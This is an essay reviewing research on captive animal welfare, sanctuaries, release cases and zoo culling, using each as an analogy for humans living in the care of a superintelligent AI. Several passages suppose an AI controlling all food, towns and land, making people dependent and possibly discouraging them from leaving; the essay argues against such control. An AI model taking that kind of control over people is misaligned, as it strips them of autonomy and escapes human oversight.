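American mink breed readily in wire cages on fur farms, while polar bears often pace for hours and lose many of their cubs even in carefully designed zoos. Preference tests can show what mink or bears want, but not why one species copes so much better than the other. To find out, biologists compare many species and look for features of life in the wild that are associated with problems in captivity. A reliable answer would let keepers predict how a species they had never kept would fare, and humans would be such a species for an AI.

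### How to compare species

Researchers collect a measure of welfare for as many captive species as they can, then find out how the same species live in the wild, for example how far they travel and what they eat. Each species counts as one data point, even if hundreds of animals contributed to its average. But the points are not independent, because related species, such as two species of bear, inherit many of their traits from the same ancestor.

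| Species | Home range | Time spent pacing |
|---|---|---|
| First bear | 100 km² | 30% |
| Second bear | 80 km² | 32% |
| First fox | 10 km² | 5% |
| Second fox | 8 km² | 6% |

The two bears range more widely and pace far more than the two foxes, but within each pair the wider-ranging species paces slightly less. The apparent link between ranging and pacing therefore comes from a single difference between bears and foxes, which may go back to one change in a distant ancestor. Bears are also much heavier than foxes, so weight would explain the pacing just as well.

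Kroshko, Clubb and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypic route-tracing in captive Carnivora is predicted by species-typical home range sizes*, deal with this problem by calculating "independent contrasts". They take the difference between each pair of closest relatives, then the differences between the estimated ancestors of those pairs, and so on down the family tree. They can then test whether differences in range tend to go with differences in pacing. The four invented species would give three contrasts, only one of which would support the idea that roaming animals pace more. Other studies use a form of regression that allows for relatedness in a similar way.

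Researchers in this area usually measure welfare by stereotypy, which means repetitive actions that can reflect frustration, repeated attempts to cope, or neurological impairment (Mellor and Mason, 2023, *Feeding, mating and animal wellbeing*). Captive carnivores mostly pace or follow some other fixed route, while hoofed animals tend to chew bars or roll their tongues.

Frequent stereotypy suggests poor welfare, but an animal that shows none may also be doing badly, since some animals respond to stress by becoming inactive. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) note in *Stereotyped behaviors* that stereotypy often persists after conditions improve, so a tiger that paces today may have acquired the habit in a worse zoo years ago. *Using the Welfare Quality® framework to develop a welfare assessment protocol* adds that chimpanzees may pick up some of these habits from one another.

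### Carnivores that keep moving on

The first large comparison, Clubb and Mason's *Captivity effects on wide-ranging carnivores* (2003), covered 33 species of carnivores such as bears, cats and foxes. It found that species that range widely in the wild had more stereotypy and more infant deaths in captivity, and found no sign that being a hunter mattered. Polar bears did worst. Associated Press (2003) reported that 65% of their infants died and that they spent 25% of their time pacing, in enclosures about a millionth the size of their normal range. Tigers paced for 16.4% of the time and lost 32% of their infants, according to *Can Zoos Ever Be Big Enough for Large Wild Animals?*. Clubb and Mason concluded that keeping such species should be "either fundamentally improved or phased out".

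Kroshko and her colleagues repeated the analysis with more animals and stricter criteria for including species. They again found that wide-ranging species paced more, but they found no link between ranging widely and infant deaths, despite having data on over 25,000 births. They could not tell whether the original link was a fluke or their own analysis had missed a real one.

It was also unclear what a wide range had to do with pacing. Wide-ranging carnivores tend to be heavier and to need more energy, for example, and any of these differences might be the real cause. Bandeli, Mellor and colleagues (2023), in *The welfare problems of wide-ranging Carnivora reflect naturally itinerant lifestyles*, tested 12 such possibilities. The best predictor was how often a species moves on from one part of its range to another, which they estimated with a simple ratio:

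ratio = d / (2√(πA))

The ratio is the distance an animal travels in a day divided by the circumference of a circle with the same area as the range it uses in a year. For an animal that walks 3.5 kilometres a day in a range of 1 km², the circumference is about 3.5 kilometres and the ratio is about 1, so it could walk round its whole territory daily. If the range were 100 km², the circumference would be about 35 kilometres and the ratio 0.1, and the animal would probably stay in one area for a while and then move to another. The actual ratios are 1.17 for red foxes, 0.36 for American mink and 0.04 for giant pandas.

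Across the 19 species with enough data, this ratio accounted for 63% of the variation in pacing time among animals that paced, or 44% without the polar bear, an extreme case. Range size alone accounted for only 18%. Species with low ratios also lost more of their young, although this link was much weaker. Polar bears that paced did so in about half of all observations, and 51.7% of zoo-born cubs died before they were a year old, compared with an estimated 45% in the wild. But red foxes lost fewer cubs in captivity than in the wild.

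How far a species travels each day made no difference to its pacing, so a larger enclosure or a running wheel may not help a polar bear much. Bandeli and her colleagues suggest giving itinerant animals more control over where they spend their time, more novelty, or harder problems to solve. Nobody has established which of these works best. Pandas are among the most itinerant species in the data, which may be one reason an open bedroom door seemed to calm them.

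### Clever parrots

Intelligence could make captivity either harder or easier. A clever animal might be bored in a cage. On the other hand, large-brained species often cope well when people build over their habitat or move them somewhere new, so they might also adapt well to cages. Mellor, McDonald Kinkaid and colleagues (2021), in *Nature calls*, tested both ideas on parrots. (This is Emma Mellor, not David Mellor, who helped devise the Five Domains.)

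Owners answered a survey about 1,378 pet parrots of 50 species. Stereotypies, which are repetitive abnormal habits, were more common in species with larger brains relative to their bodies. Relative brain size accounted for 26% of the variation between species in habits such as biting the bars, and 19% in whole-body habits such as pacing. Monk parakeets were among the species most prone to these problems even though they are very successful invaders in the wild, so their ability to cope with new places did not protect them in captivity.

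Feather-plucking was more common in parrot species whose wild food takes a lot of handling, such as nuts and insects, but brain size did not predict it. A parrot fed processed pellets may still have the urge to crack and peel things, and pluck its own feathers instead. Or the bird may pluck because it lacks some nutrient found in its natural food. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

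Parrots that eat many kinds of food or live in many kinds of habitat did no better or worse than specialists. The study therefore supported neither the idea that generalists suffer more from boredom nor the idea that they settle in more easily.

The result about brains has some weaknesses. In a 1991 census of 115 species, large-brained parrots bred about as well in captivity as small-brained ones. Small-brained parrots might be just as stressed but show it by sitting still. The researchers doubt this, partly because birds tend to lose relative brain size under domestication, which may mean that large brains are a handicap there. Kroshko and her co-authors found no effect of brain volume on pacing in carnivores. For now, the evidence suggests that captivity is hard on clever parrots, but not that it is hard on clever animals in general.

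### Longer lives in zoos

Most mammals seem to live longer in zoos than in the wild. In *Comparative analyses of longevity and senescence reveal variable survival benefits*, Tidière, Gaillard and colleagues (2016) compared zoo and wild populations of 59 species. They defined longevity as the age by which 90% of the animals that survived their first year had died. By this measure, 84% of the species lived longer in zoos, including every carnivore.

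The definition leaves out animals that die in their first year, so it misses the heavy loss of cubs in some species. Fast-breeding, short-lived species gained most from captivity, because zoos protect them from predators and hunger. Species that mature late and have few young gained little, and some did slightly worse in zoos than in the wild.

Elephants are the best-known exception to the general rule. *Compromised Survivorship in Zoo Elephants* (Clubb, Rowcliffe and colleagues) compared females in European zoos with wild African elephants in Kenya's Amboseli National Park and Asian elephants working in the Burmese timber industry.

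| Female elephants | Median lifespan |
|---|---|
| African, born in zoos | 16.9 years |
| African, Amboseli, all deaths | 35.9 years |
| African, Amboseli, without deaths caused by people | 56.0 years |
| Asian, born in zoos | 18.9 years |
| Asian, born in timber camps | 41.7 years |

The figure for African elephants in zoos is uncertain, because the data set no upper limit on the estimate. The data also end in 2005, and Tidière and colleagues point out that many zoos have since built new elephant enclosures, whose effects on survival will take many years to show. But the gap is large, and some details suggest that zoos themselves were responsible. Asian elephants born in zoos died earlier as adults than those caught in the wild, which had typically arrived at about age three. Moving an Asian elephant between zoos raised its risk of death for about four years. Clubb and colleagues think stress,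 obesity or both are the likely causes.

The timber elephants lived longer than the zoo elephants even though people treated them harshly in some ways. They have set workloads, and their handlers begin taming them at about age four. *Taming age mortality in semi-captive Asian elephants* reports that the death rate rose by 55% for males and 66% for females between ages three and four. Wild calves in Amboseli had no such peak. But according to *Early reproductive investment, senescence and lifetime reproductive success in female Asian elephants*, the working elephants also forage unsupervised in the forest for up to 14 hours a night. The time without supervision may be good for them, but so may the exercise or the natural food, and the comparison cannot separate their effects.

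*Survival improvements of marine mammals in zoological institutions mirror historical advances in human longevity* finds that polar bears have consistently survived better in zoos than in the wild, and that females of four species now have a life expectancy in zoos 1.65 to 3.55 times as long as in the wild. Judged by life expectancy alone, polar bears do well in captivity, but their pacing and cub deaths make them one of the most troubled captive carnivores.

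King penguins also live longer in zoos, but not necessarily in better health. Cristofari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Lifestyle change accelerates epigenetic ageing in King penguins*, found that half of zoo penguins were still alive at about 20.7 years, compared with 13.5 years in the wild. They also took blood from 64 males and estimated their biological age from chemical marks on their DNA. The zoo birds' bodies seemed 2.6 to 6.5 years older than those of wild birds of the same age. The researchers compare the zoo birds to people in rich countries, who eat well, move little and live long but not always healthily. All 64 birds were still alive, so the study can't show that the ones that aged fastest will die first.

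A penguin in a zoo probably lives longer than one in the wild because no seal will eat it and it will not starve at sea. Lifespan is a good measure of how well keepers protect animals from such dangers, but we can learn little from it about how the animals feel.

### Would humans adjust?

If the findings about parrots apply to humans, we should expect to find captivity hard, because our brains are very large for our bodies and we put a lot of work into preparing food. We also mature late and have few children, so judging by other mammals, captivity might not lengthen our lives much, although an AI with better medicine could change that.

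Other human traits suggest that we would adjust easily. People live in deserts and on sea ice, eat almost anything, and can learn a new way of life within a generation. If flexibility helps animals settle into captivity, humans should do at least as well as any other species. That idea is plausible, but it failed its best test, because a broad diet and range of habitats didn't help the parrots. The prediction that humans would do badly rests mainly on a correlation in one group of birds, so neither set of traits is strong enough evidence to settle how we would fare.

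The finding about itinerant carnivores is even harder to apply to humans. Red foxes and polar bears each have a typical way of moving around, but humans vary so much that an average would describe very few of them. Some peoples move camp several times a year, while a farmer may spend her whole life in one valley.

Humans also lie outside all of these samples. *Bias and Misrepresentation of Science Undermines Productive Discourse on Animal Welfare Policy* criticises writers who used the carnivore research to argue that tanks necessarily cause chronic stress in killer whales, and argues that the best evidence about the space a species needs would come from studying that species. This objection is stronger for humans, whose brains are so far outside the range for parrots that nobody could sensibly extrapolate from the parrot results. Even our closest relatives may be a poor guide. *A Metric-Based,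 Meta-Analytic Appraisal of Environmental Enrichment Efficacy in Captive Primates* (2025) found that a primate's taxonomic family did not predict how well enrichment worked, though the data on some families were thin.

The studies also compare species only in the conditions people gave them. Large-brained parrots do worse in ordinary pet owners' homes, but they might not do worse everywhere, and an AI might be a much better keeper than the average parrot owner. The practical advice in this research is more useful for thinking about humans than its correlations are. Mellor and her colleagues say that if owners cannot supply suitable food and mental stimulation, perhaps they should stop keeping such parrots, much as Clubb and Mason said of wide-ranging carnivores. By the same standard, an AI that could not work out how to keep humans well would have a reason to stop keeping them.

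### Prisoners and Antarctic crews

Confined humans may offer little direct evidence of how people would fare in the care of an AI. Prisoners and crews who winter at Antarctic stations both live for months in a few buildings with people they didn't choose, but the two groups differ in almost everything else, and neither is much like a population in an AI's care.

| | Prisoners | Antarctic winter crews | Humans kept by an AI |
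|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | They did not agree to it | They applied for the job | Most might never have agreed |
| Selection | Many were poor or unwell beforehand | Employers screen them for health and temperament | Everyone, including children and the sick |
| Purpose | Usually punishment | Paid work that they trained for | Care |
| Ending | Usually a release date | A relief ship or plane | Possibly none |

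If prisoners are more depressed than other people, confinement may be the cause, but so may the shame of a conviction, the loss of a job, violence from other inmates, or an illness that began years earlier. Comparing prisoners with similar people who received a different sentence would reduce the differences that existed before sentencing, but it would not separate the effects of confinement from those of the rest of the punishment. Evidence from prisons therefore probably overstates the harm of confinement itself.

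Evidence from Antarctic crews is likely to mislead in the opposite direction. A crew may stay cheerful through the winter because the employer turned away everyone who seemed unlikely to cope. Crew members also chose to go, have work that matters to them, and know when they will leave. But darkness, cold and distance from any hospital would be hard on anybody, and an AI could spare people all of these.

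A cleaner test of confinement would study people who had not volunteered, been selected, or been confined as punishment. Quarantine during an epidemic comes closer, but it rarely lasts long, and the disease itself frightens people. Nursing-home residents like those in the plant experiment stay longer, but many moved in because they were already frail.

Prisoners and Antarctic crews have also nearly all grown up outside. That may matter a great deal, though it is not obvious whether it helps or hurts. Kroshko and her co-authors suggested that carnivores that had known the wild might be more frustrated in a cage, or that captivity might harm the developing brains of those that grow up in it. They hoped to compare wild-caught with captive-bred animals, but gave up because they could find the origins of only about 15% of them. Among Asian elephants in zoos, at least, those born in captivity died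 sooner. So even if the first humans living under an AI coped as well as an Antarctic crew, their grandchildren might not.

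## Sanctuaries and the possibility of leaving

If zoos phased out polar bears, someone would still have to care for the bears they already had, because a bear that has never caught a seal would probably starve on the sea ice. Sanctuaries take in animals in this position, usually after other people have used them for research, farming or entertainment.

Anyone can call a place a sanctuary, including the owner of a petting zoo, so the main accrediting body identifies genuine ones largely by what they don't do. Under the Global Federation of Animal Sanctuaries' *Operations Standards* (2020), a sanctuary may not sell its animals, their offspring or their by-products. It may not breed them on purpose, except in some programmes that release endangered species. Visitors may come only on supervised educational tours and may not touch wild animals. Staff may not change feeding times so that visitors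 can watch.

Each of these rules removes a reason to keep an animal for someone else's benefit, but other such reasons remain. A sanctuary still needs donations, and a famous chimpanzee may attract more than an unknown one.

A sanctuary still confines its animals. The standards call for a secure perimeter and a written plan for escapes. Every exit must close securely to keep the animals in, but open easily from the inside so that staff can get out.

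### Captivity as a remedy

The Global Federation of Animal Sanctuaries' *Legitimate Sanctuaries versus Pseudo-Sanctuaries* describes sanctuary work as making up, as far as people can, for the wrongs done to individual animals. But if it was wrong to take a chimpanzee from the forest and lock it in a laboratory, a sanctuary that keeps it locked in for the rest of its life seems to continue that wrong.

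The usual defence of keeping the chimpanzee is that it would now be worse off free. This is a good defence, but it holds only as long as release would be worse for the animal, so a keeper has to reconsider if the animal recovers. It does not justify creating new captives, which is one reason for the rule against breeding. It also fails if the keeper is responsible for the animal's helplessness. Suppose a sanctuary takes in an orphaned fox, never lets it learn to hunt, and then keeps it because it can't hunt. The fox may need to stay, but the sanctuary has wronged it. An AI that took over all farming and let human skills die out would be in the same position if it later defended people's dependence on it by saying that they could no longer feed themselves.

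### Keiko's release

Keiko was the orca in the 1993 film *Free Willy*. People had captured him near Iceland when he was very young, and he had spent years performing in marine parks. After the film, supporters paid to move him to a sea pen in Iceland and prepare him for life in the ocean. In 2002 he swam to Norway, where he sought out people, and he died there in December 2003.

HuffPost's *Keiko (Free Willy)* defends the release partly on the ground that he lived to 27, when captive male orcas seldom live past 20. But Keiko was already in his mid-twenties when he left Iceland, so the fairer comparison is with captive males that had also reached that age. He had also spent most of his life in captivity, so his age is hardly evidence that the open sea was good for him. But his death does not prove the release was a mistake, since he might have died at the same age in a tank.

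A right to leave means that nobody may stop you. It differs from the ability to live after leaving, which depends on your skills, your health and what is outside. The wish to stay is a preference you could have with or without that right or ability. Keiko had the open sea in front of him, which is about as close as an orca can get to a right to leave, but it is doubtful whether he could have managed without people. HuffPost says he was never far from people who cared for him, which was kind but also suggests that he was not independent. His interest in people may have been a wish for company, food or both.

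HuffPost contrasts Keiko with Springer, a young orca that the US government's ocean agency rescued, treated and sent home. According to the agency's teaching material, her chance of success outweighed the risks. She had spent only weeks in human care, compared with Keiko's two decades. Two cases don't prove much, but a keeper who plans to release an animal should probably do so before it forgets how to live outside captivity.

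### The chimpanzees at Alamogordo

The dispute over the former research chimpanzees at the Alamogordo Primate Facility in New Mexico was about who should keep them; nobody proposed to release them. Under a US law passed in 2000, such chimpanzees retire to a federal sanctuary system, which includes Chimp Haven in Louisiana. But in 2019 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the agency responsible for them, decided that dozens of old or sick ones should stay at Alamogordo. New Hampshire Public Radio (2022) reports that officials thought the journey could be stressful for animals that had spent decades in one familiar place. A judge ruled against the agency, noting that Congress had expected some of the retired chimpanzees to be old and sick.

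The ruling settled the legal question, but the officials could still have been right about the risk of moving the chimpanzees. The Humane Society of the United States, which sued the agency, replies that hundreds of chimpanzees had moved to Chimp Haven without one dying on the way. It adds that a female called Ladybird moved at 55 and lived to 62. This is encouraging, but a move can do harm long after the journey, as it seems to have done to Asian elephants in zoos. A better test would compare, over several years, chimpanzees who moved with others of similar age and health who stayed.

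The advocates' most damning figure comes from Humane World Action Fund (2024), which says that 18 chimpanzees died while the agency delayed. Those chimpanzees lost the chance to live somewhere better, but many were old, and the figure does not show how many would have lived longer in Louisiana.

According to Michigan Public (2024), the agency changed its mind when it learned that more than half of the caregivers at Alamogordo expected to leave by July 2025. The caregivers were part of what made the place familiar to the chimpanzees, and they were free to leave, unlike the chimpanzees. ABC News' *Retired research chimps to be moved from New Mexico to a Louisiana* quotes the agency as saying that the move was best for "the welfare of all these chimpanzees", much the same reason it had given for keeping them at Alamogordo.

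By April 2025, 21 chimpanzees had moved in four transports, and none remained at Alamogordo. Michigan Public (2025) describes two of them, Al and Kamaka, who had lived as a pair. At Chimp Haven they joined another male and four females. As far as the staff knew, the two had never lived with females in captivity.

The chimpanzees may have been at ease in Alamogordo, New Mexico, but they had never seen Chimp Haven, so they could not have preferred Alamogordo to it. Letting them try Chimp Haven would have required the journey that officials were worried about.

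Donaldson and Kymlicka, in *Farmed Animal Sanctuaries* (2015), describe three turkeys that did get such a trial, a male and two females at a private sanctuary in Ontario. They belonged to a hardy breed and could fly over the fences, and wild turkeys often visited. The females began to come and go. One nested outside, perhaps because the staff removed eggs laid inside, and brought back a chick. Eventually both females left with the chick to join the wild flock. The male stayed and became the companion of two ducks.

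Nobody knows what happened to the females, and they would have been safer inside. But they had experienced life on both sides of the fence before they left. The male could have flown over it too, so his decision to stay is better evidence of what he wanted than the behaviour of a chimpanzee behind a locked door.

### Refuges and communities

Donaldson and Kymlicka's main complaint is about how people run sanctuaries for farm animals. They argue that many are refuges in which caring people make all the important decisions. The animals have what Donaldson and Kymlicka call "micro-agency", such as choosing a friend or a place to sleep, but rarely "macro-agency", the chance to try different ways of life. Staff usually decide which species live together and how far the animals may wander.

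Donaldson and Kymlicka compare sanctuaries to what the sociologist Erving Goffman called total institutions, such as orphanages and asylums, where people live an enclosed life under rules that others make. Good intentions don't solve the problem and can hide it, because a nurse who spends all day relieving pain is unlikely to think of herself as restricting anyone. Sanctuaries also promise "forever homes", and strict rules that people may put up with for a month in an emergency shelter would be much harder to justify for life.

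As an alternative, they propose communities that the animals help to shape. At the Pig Preserve in Tennessee, about 100 pigs share 100 acres and sort themselves into groups. By the Preserve's own account, pigs known for fighting elsewhere usually calm down there. At VINE, a sanctuary in Vermont, the founders like to make important decisions in the barn among the animals. The cows cannot follow the discussion, but their presence reminds people whom the decisions affect.

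Their human model is Botton Village in Yorkshire, home to about 280 people, 150 of whom have intellectual disabilities. The others live there as neighbours and host families, not as paid carers. Residents with disabilities work, take part in decisions, and told researchers they were very satisfied with their lives. Critics object that such villages segregate disabled people again.

The philosopher Alasdair Cochrane doubts that animals need this kind of freedom. He argues that they cannot form and revise an idea of a good life, so people may decide for them as long as their basic interests are met. Donaldson and Kymlicka reply that many people and animals find out how they want to live by trial and error, without reflecting on it. The turkeys give this reply some support. But even if Cochrane is right about animals, his argument would not justify an AI making such decisions for most humans,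 because they can form and revise an idea of a good life.

Someone who runs a sanctuary could answer that much of this is impractical. Some turkeys have such thin skin that a male can tear a female's back when he mounts her, so staff have to separate them or watch them closely. A cow that falls on a wooded hillside may lie there for hours. Eccles and Chang's *The Inescapable Harms of Animal Agriculture* lists avian influenza among the growing threats to sanctuaries, and a hen that mixes with wild birds is presumably more likely to catch it. Space is also short, and land given to roaming pigs cannot house newly rescued animals.

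Donaldson and Kymlicka accept that the risks are real but say good design can reduce many of them. VINE, for example, built shelters that chickens can enter and larger animals cannot. This seems right for sanctuaries that can afford it, though a poor one may have to keep more fences. A superintelligent AI with plenty of land and excellent medicine would have less of an excuse. It could not justify restricting people by claiming that it lacked the resources to supervise a freer life.

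### Five ways to live with AI

*Will You Be AI's Pet?* (Jones, 2026), a lecture at Gresham College, compares five ways humans might live with AI to the lives of a dog, a cat, a reptile, a bird and a fish. Jones, a computer scientist, is mainly concerned with present technology, such as sensors that monitor old people at home, and thinks visions of a superintelligent takeover distract from nearer dangers. His comparisons are still useful for thinking about AI as a keeper, because the five lives differ in how free a person would be to leave. The last column below adds that freedom to his descriptions.

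| Life | What the AI does, according to Jones | Could a person leave? |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | Orders her groceries, spots illness early and arranges company | Perhaps, but she gradually forgets how to provide for herself |
| Cat | Helps her without supervising | Yes, and she can also refuse its help |
| Reptile | Offers choices within a structured environment | Only as far as the edge of that environment |
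| Bird | Protects her but holds her in a system too rigid for her abilities | No, although she might manage outside |
| Fish | Engineers her whole environment | No, and she could not survive outside |

A life like a dog's is the one in which a person could most easily lose her freedom without noticing. If she can no longer cook, shop or find a doctor, nobody has to lock the door to keep her there. She may sincerely want to stay, but after twenty years she has little idea of what else she could do.

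Jones's remedy is "human re-wilding", meaning that designers should intervene less and let people make inefficient choices. He describes a project at Swansea that gave older people the data from their own homes in playful forms, so that they could interpret it themselves and not just be monitored. This could slow the loss of ability, but people's ability to leave also depends on what is outside.

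Jones imagines a cat pushing through the flap in the back door to spend the night hunting. The owner fitted the flap, but the cat can use it to reach mice, other gardens and neighbours who may put out food. If the owner had every house and garden in the district, the cat could go out whenever it liked but would still be on the owner's property.

### If one AI ran everywhere

Suppose the AI that runs the hypothetical town of ten thousand also runs every other town. The furniture maker could move to one where people may swim in the river, and she might be much happier there. But the same AI would make the rules in both places, whereas the chimpanzees at least moved to a different keeper.

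Captive animals also need other keepers in case their own fails. The Wildlife Waystation, a refuge in California, closed abruptly in 2019 because it had run out of money. The Los Angeles Times' *Rescued chimps bid sad farewell to their California home* (2022) reported that its last ten chimpanzees were still there three years later, waiting for new homes. Placing them was hard even though other sanctuaries existed. If a single AI supplied everyone's food and shelter and then broke down, nobody else would be ready to take people in.

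To make leaving possible, the AI would have to stay out of some land and water where people could make their own rules and grow their own food. They would also need tools, seeds and some people who still knew how to farm. The place would have to be big enough for a community, because someone who may only leave alone can hardly use the right to leave. People would also need to hear about the place from someone other than the AI, which could otherwise frighten them into staying.

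People should be able to come back as well. If leaving were final, they would have to choose before they knew what life outside was like. The turkeys could try living outside before they decided. A way back would matter even more to children born outside, who never chose to do without the AI's medicine and might die of diseases it could cure. The AI could offer treatment at the border and let families come and go. It might also have good reason to check that nobody outside was building a weapon that threatened others, but this would not entitle it to decide what people there planted or whom they elected.

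## Breeding control, contraception and culling

Most sanctuaries do not breed their animals, so a place opens up whenever one dies. A zoo that hopes to keep a species for centuries has to let some animals breed and then find room for the young. Zoos therefore decide which animals have offspring, how many they have, and sometimes how long the offspring live.

### Choosing which animals breed

For many species, a coordinator recommends pairings for all the zoos in a region. She works from a studbook, which Hahn-Klimroth, Meireles and colleagues (2025), in *A semi-automatic approach to study population dynamics based on population pyramids*, describe as a detailed genetic and demographic record of the population. She uses it to calculate the kinship of any two animals. *Management of diversity and inbreeding when importing new stock* defines kinship as the probability that two copies of a gene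 picked at random, one from each animal, descend from the same ancestral copy. Without inbreeding, full siblings have a kinship of 0.25. An animal's kinship with itself is 0.5, because two random picks land on the same copy half the time.

An animal's mean kinship is its average kinship with every animal in the population, including itself:

mkᵢ = (fᵢ₁ + fᵢ₂ + … + fᵢₙ) / n

Here fᵢⱼ is the kinship of animals i and j, and n is the number of animals. Gene diversity is one minus the average of the animals' mean kinships, as *Statistical analysis in support of maintaining a healthy traditional Siamese cat population* sets out. Suppose a region's zoos have five giraffes, and three of them are full siblings whose parents are dead.

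| Giraffe | Relatives in the population | Sum of kinships | Mean kinship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anton | Berta and Carla | 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Berta | Anton and Carla | 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Carla | Anton and Berta | 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Dora | None | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Emil | None | 0.5 | 0.10 |

The average is 0.16, so gene diversity is 0.84. If Dora died, it would fall to about 0.78. If Anton died, it would rise slightly, to 0.844. His death would not add any genetic variant, and might remove one that his sisters didn't inherit. The figure would rise only because his parents' genes would make up a smaller share of the total. Anton is surplus to the plan because he has two sisters, even though he may be in perfect health.

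*16 Years of breed management brings substantial improvement in population genetics* reports that Ballou and Lacy proposed in 1994 managing captive populations by mean kinship, and that zoos worldwide have adopted the method. In Ballou and Lacy's comparison, it worked better than random mating or simply avoiding inbreeding as far as possible.

But the method only identifies which animals should breed, so it can't determine which ones should live. Planners can leave non-breeding animals out of the calculation, so Anton could live out his life without breeding and the result wouldn't change. The case for killing him depends on his taking up a place that another giraffe could use.

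### Three ways to limit numbers

Zoos can allow breeding and kill the surplus animals, limit births with contraceptives, or stop breeding altogether by sterilising animals or separating the sexes.

| | Breed and cull | Contraception | No breeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Healthy animals die early | Animals can live to old age, but some drugs have side effects | Animals can live to old age |
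| Parental behaviour | Adults court, mate and raise young | Fewer adults raise young, and less often | None |
| Later fertility | Regular breeding helps to preserve it | It may not return after a long interruption | Age or surgery ends it |
| Age of the population | Many young and few old | Fewer young and more old | Only old animals, and then none |

Zoo associations disagree about which policy is best. The European Association of Zoos and Aquaria (EAZA) accepts breeding control, contraception and culling to some extent. EAZA's *Position Statement on Management Euthanasia/Culling* (2023) allows members to kill a healthy animal if, for example, its presence threatens the population's viability or disrupts its social group, but does not require any zoo to do so. The Australasian Zoo and Aquarium Association, by contrast, tells its members to minimise unnecessary breeding.

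*Aging populations threaten conservation goals of zoos* (Meireles, Hahn-Klimroth and colleagues, 2026) provides the main evidence against limiting births. It examined 774 mammal populations in North American and European zoos between 1970 and 2023. A chart of a fast-breeding population by age looks like a pyramid, with many young animals at the bottom and few old ones at the top. Over the period, more and more of the populations became diamond-shaped, with few young animals. The share of females breeding fell in 49% of the North American populations and 68% of the European ones. Such populations recover less easily from an epidemic or a few bad breeding seasons, and some of their females may have gone so long without breeding that they no longer can.

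Hoofed animals had the lowest proportion of old animals and the highest proportion of breeding females. Meireles and colleagues suggest that zoos may be more willing to cull hoofed animals or sell them to private owners. The researchers could not test this because they did not know why individual animals had died. All but one of the researchers work for zoos or have close ties to them.

Che‐Castaldo, Gray and colleagues (2021), in *Expected demographic and genetic declines not found*, studied more than 400 populations over nearly 20 years, and most did not show the feared declines. Both studies could be right, because a population of ageing animals can maintain its numbers and much of its gene diversity until the animals start to die. If so, the figures would give little warning of a decline.

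Contraception can also benefit animals. *Improving wild animal welfare through contraception* cites studies in which contraception improved the body condition of wild horses, sheep, rabbits and deer. But fewer births help wild animals partly by leaving more food for the rest, so the benefit may be smaller in zoos, where all the animals are already fed.

### Marius and the Nuremberg baboons

In February 2014, Copenhagen Zoo killed Marius, a healthy young giraffe. According to DW's *Giraffe killing defended*, the zoo said it wanted to prevent inbreeding and make room for giraffes that mattered more to its programme, and EAZA fully supported it. The next month the zoo killed several lions. It said the old ones had to make way for a new generation, and that other lions would have killed the cubs. Critics asked why the zoo had not used contraception or sent Marius elsewhere. Killing Marius was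 legal in Denmark, so the dispute was about ethics.

On 29 July 2025 Nuremberg's zoo killed twelve Guinea baboons, and whether the law allowed this is in dispute. Rhein-Zeitung's *Hunderte Anzeigen* (2026) reports that the group had grown to 43 in an enclosure meant for 25 and their young. The zoo had earlier sent baboons to France, China and Spain, but it could no longer find places it considered suitable and had turned down offers from other institutions. It said contraception had not worked as hoped. Resenhoeft's *Pavian-Nachwuchs in Nürnberg* reports that the zoo stopped preventing births in 2018, partly because of bad experiences with contraceptives and partly because it thinks breeding is important to the group's health and social life.

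The zoo calls the baboons a reserve for a species that is declining in the wild. The conservation group Pro Wildlife obtained 35 years of the zoo's records and counted 187 births but no baboons brought in from outside. It says that decades of inbreeding disprove the zoo's claim. The zoo replies that it did bring in some baboons related to the group, although they did not breed, and that it sees no sign of inherited disease. If the zoo is right, the present animals are healthy, but a group descended entirely from a few animals caught in the 1940s can preserve only a small part of the species' variation. PETA Deutschland's *Ein Jahr nach den Paviantötungen in Nürnberg fordert PETA* (2026) blames the deaths on the zoo's own breeding policy and says that calling it population management does not excuse them.

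German law forbids killing an animal without a reasonable ground, such as producing food or relieving suffering. Nobody has settled whether a full enclosure counts as one. In 2010 a court convicted the head of Magdeburg Zoo and three of his staff of killing three tiger cubs without such a ground. In the baboon case, prosecutors had received nearly 800 complaints by July 2026 and were still investigating. By then the zoo in that case had 31 baboons, again more than the enclosure was meant for, and was still letting them breed.

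The baboons' overcrowding was foreseeable, because a zoo that stops preventing births and cannot place the young will eventually have more animals than it can house. Seven months before the killings, an article co-written by the zoo's director, Dag Encke, urged zoos to let animals breed and to cull the surplus (summarised in the University of Zurich's *Rethinking Population Management in Zoos*).

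### The argument for culling

The case that EAZA and these researchers make comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. The survival of a population can matter more than the life of one animal in it.
2. Zoos have limited space.
3. Breeding is good for the animals.
4. A painless death wrongs no one.
5. So zoos may let animals breed and painlessly kill those they have no room for.

A population does not feel anything, so its survival matters because of what it makes possible. In one of the best cases, a herd of European bison in a German zoo has supplied animals for release in Azerbaijan and Romania. But zoos also keep species that are in no danger, and populations that will never supply animals for release. Conservation cannot justify killing an animal whose death does little for it, and Pro Wildlife argues that this applies to the Nuremberg baboons.

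Space is limited, but zoos decide how to use it, and they could keep fewer species and give each more room. Meireles and colleagues discuss this option, but object that it takes a long time and abandons species that may need help later. The objection is serious if the space goes to endangered animals, but weak if it goes to whatever visitors like best. EAZA tells its members to give priority to animals that can contribute to the breeding programme, so a zoo with free space may still deny a place to an old or closely related animal.

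The claim that breeding is good for animals has more support than many pet owners might expect. EAZA says that in some species, females that seldom breed may become infertile early or develop abnormalities of the reproductive tract. Raising young also keeps animals absorbed for months, which few toys can do. But these benefits go to the parents, and culling harms the young even if their mother does not mind. EAZA requires that a cull not harm the parents' welfare, which presumably means waiting until they no longer look after the young.

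The ethics of culling therefore depends on whether a painless death wrongs the animal that dies. EAZA writes that "modern welfare science regards lack of life as a neutral position". A dead baboon is indeed neither happy nor miserable, but one that would have had ten more good years has lost them, and EAZA's view, like the Farm Animal Welfare Council's scale, gives that loss no weight. Yet in the same paragraph, EAZA says that a population's viability may take precedence over an individual's "right to life", a right the animal would not have if death could not wrong it.

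Philosophers call an individual replaceable if killing it does no overall harm as long as another with an equally good life takes its place. Imagine an enclosure with room for ten baboons over twenty years. It could hold ten baboons that each live for twenty years, or forty that each live for five. Both add up to 200 years of baboon life, and the younger group might be livelier. Someone who counts only the number and quality of those years has no reason to object to the thirty additional deaths. Regan's complaint about the cup applies here too, because on this view it makes no difference which baboon the good years belong to.

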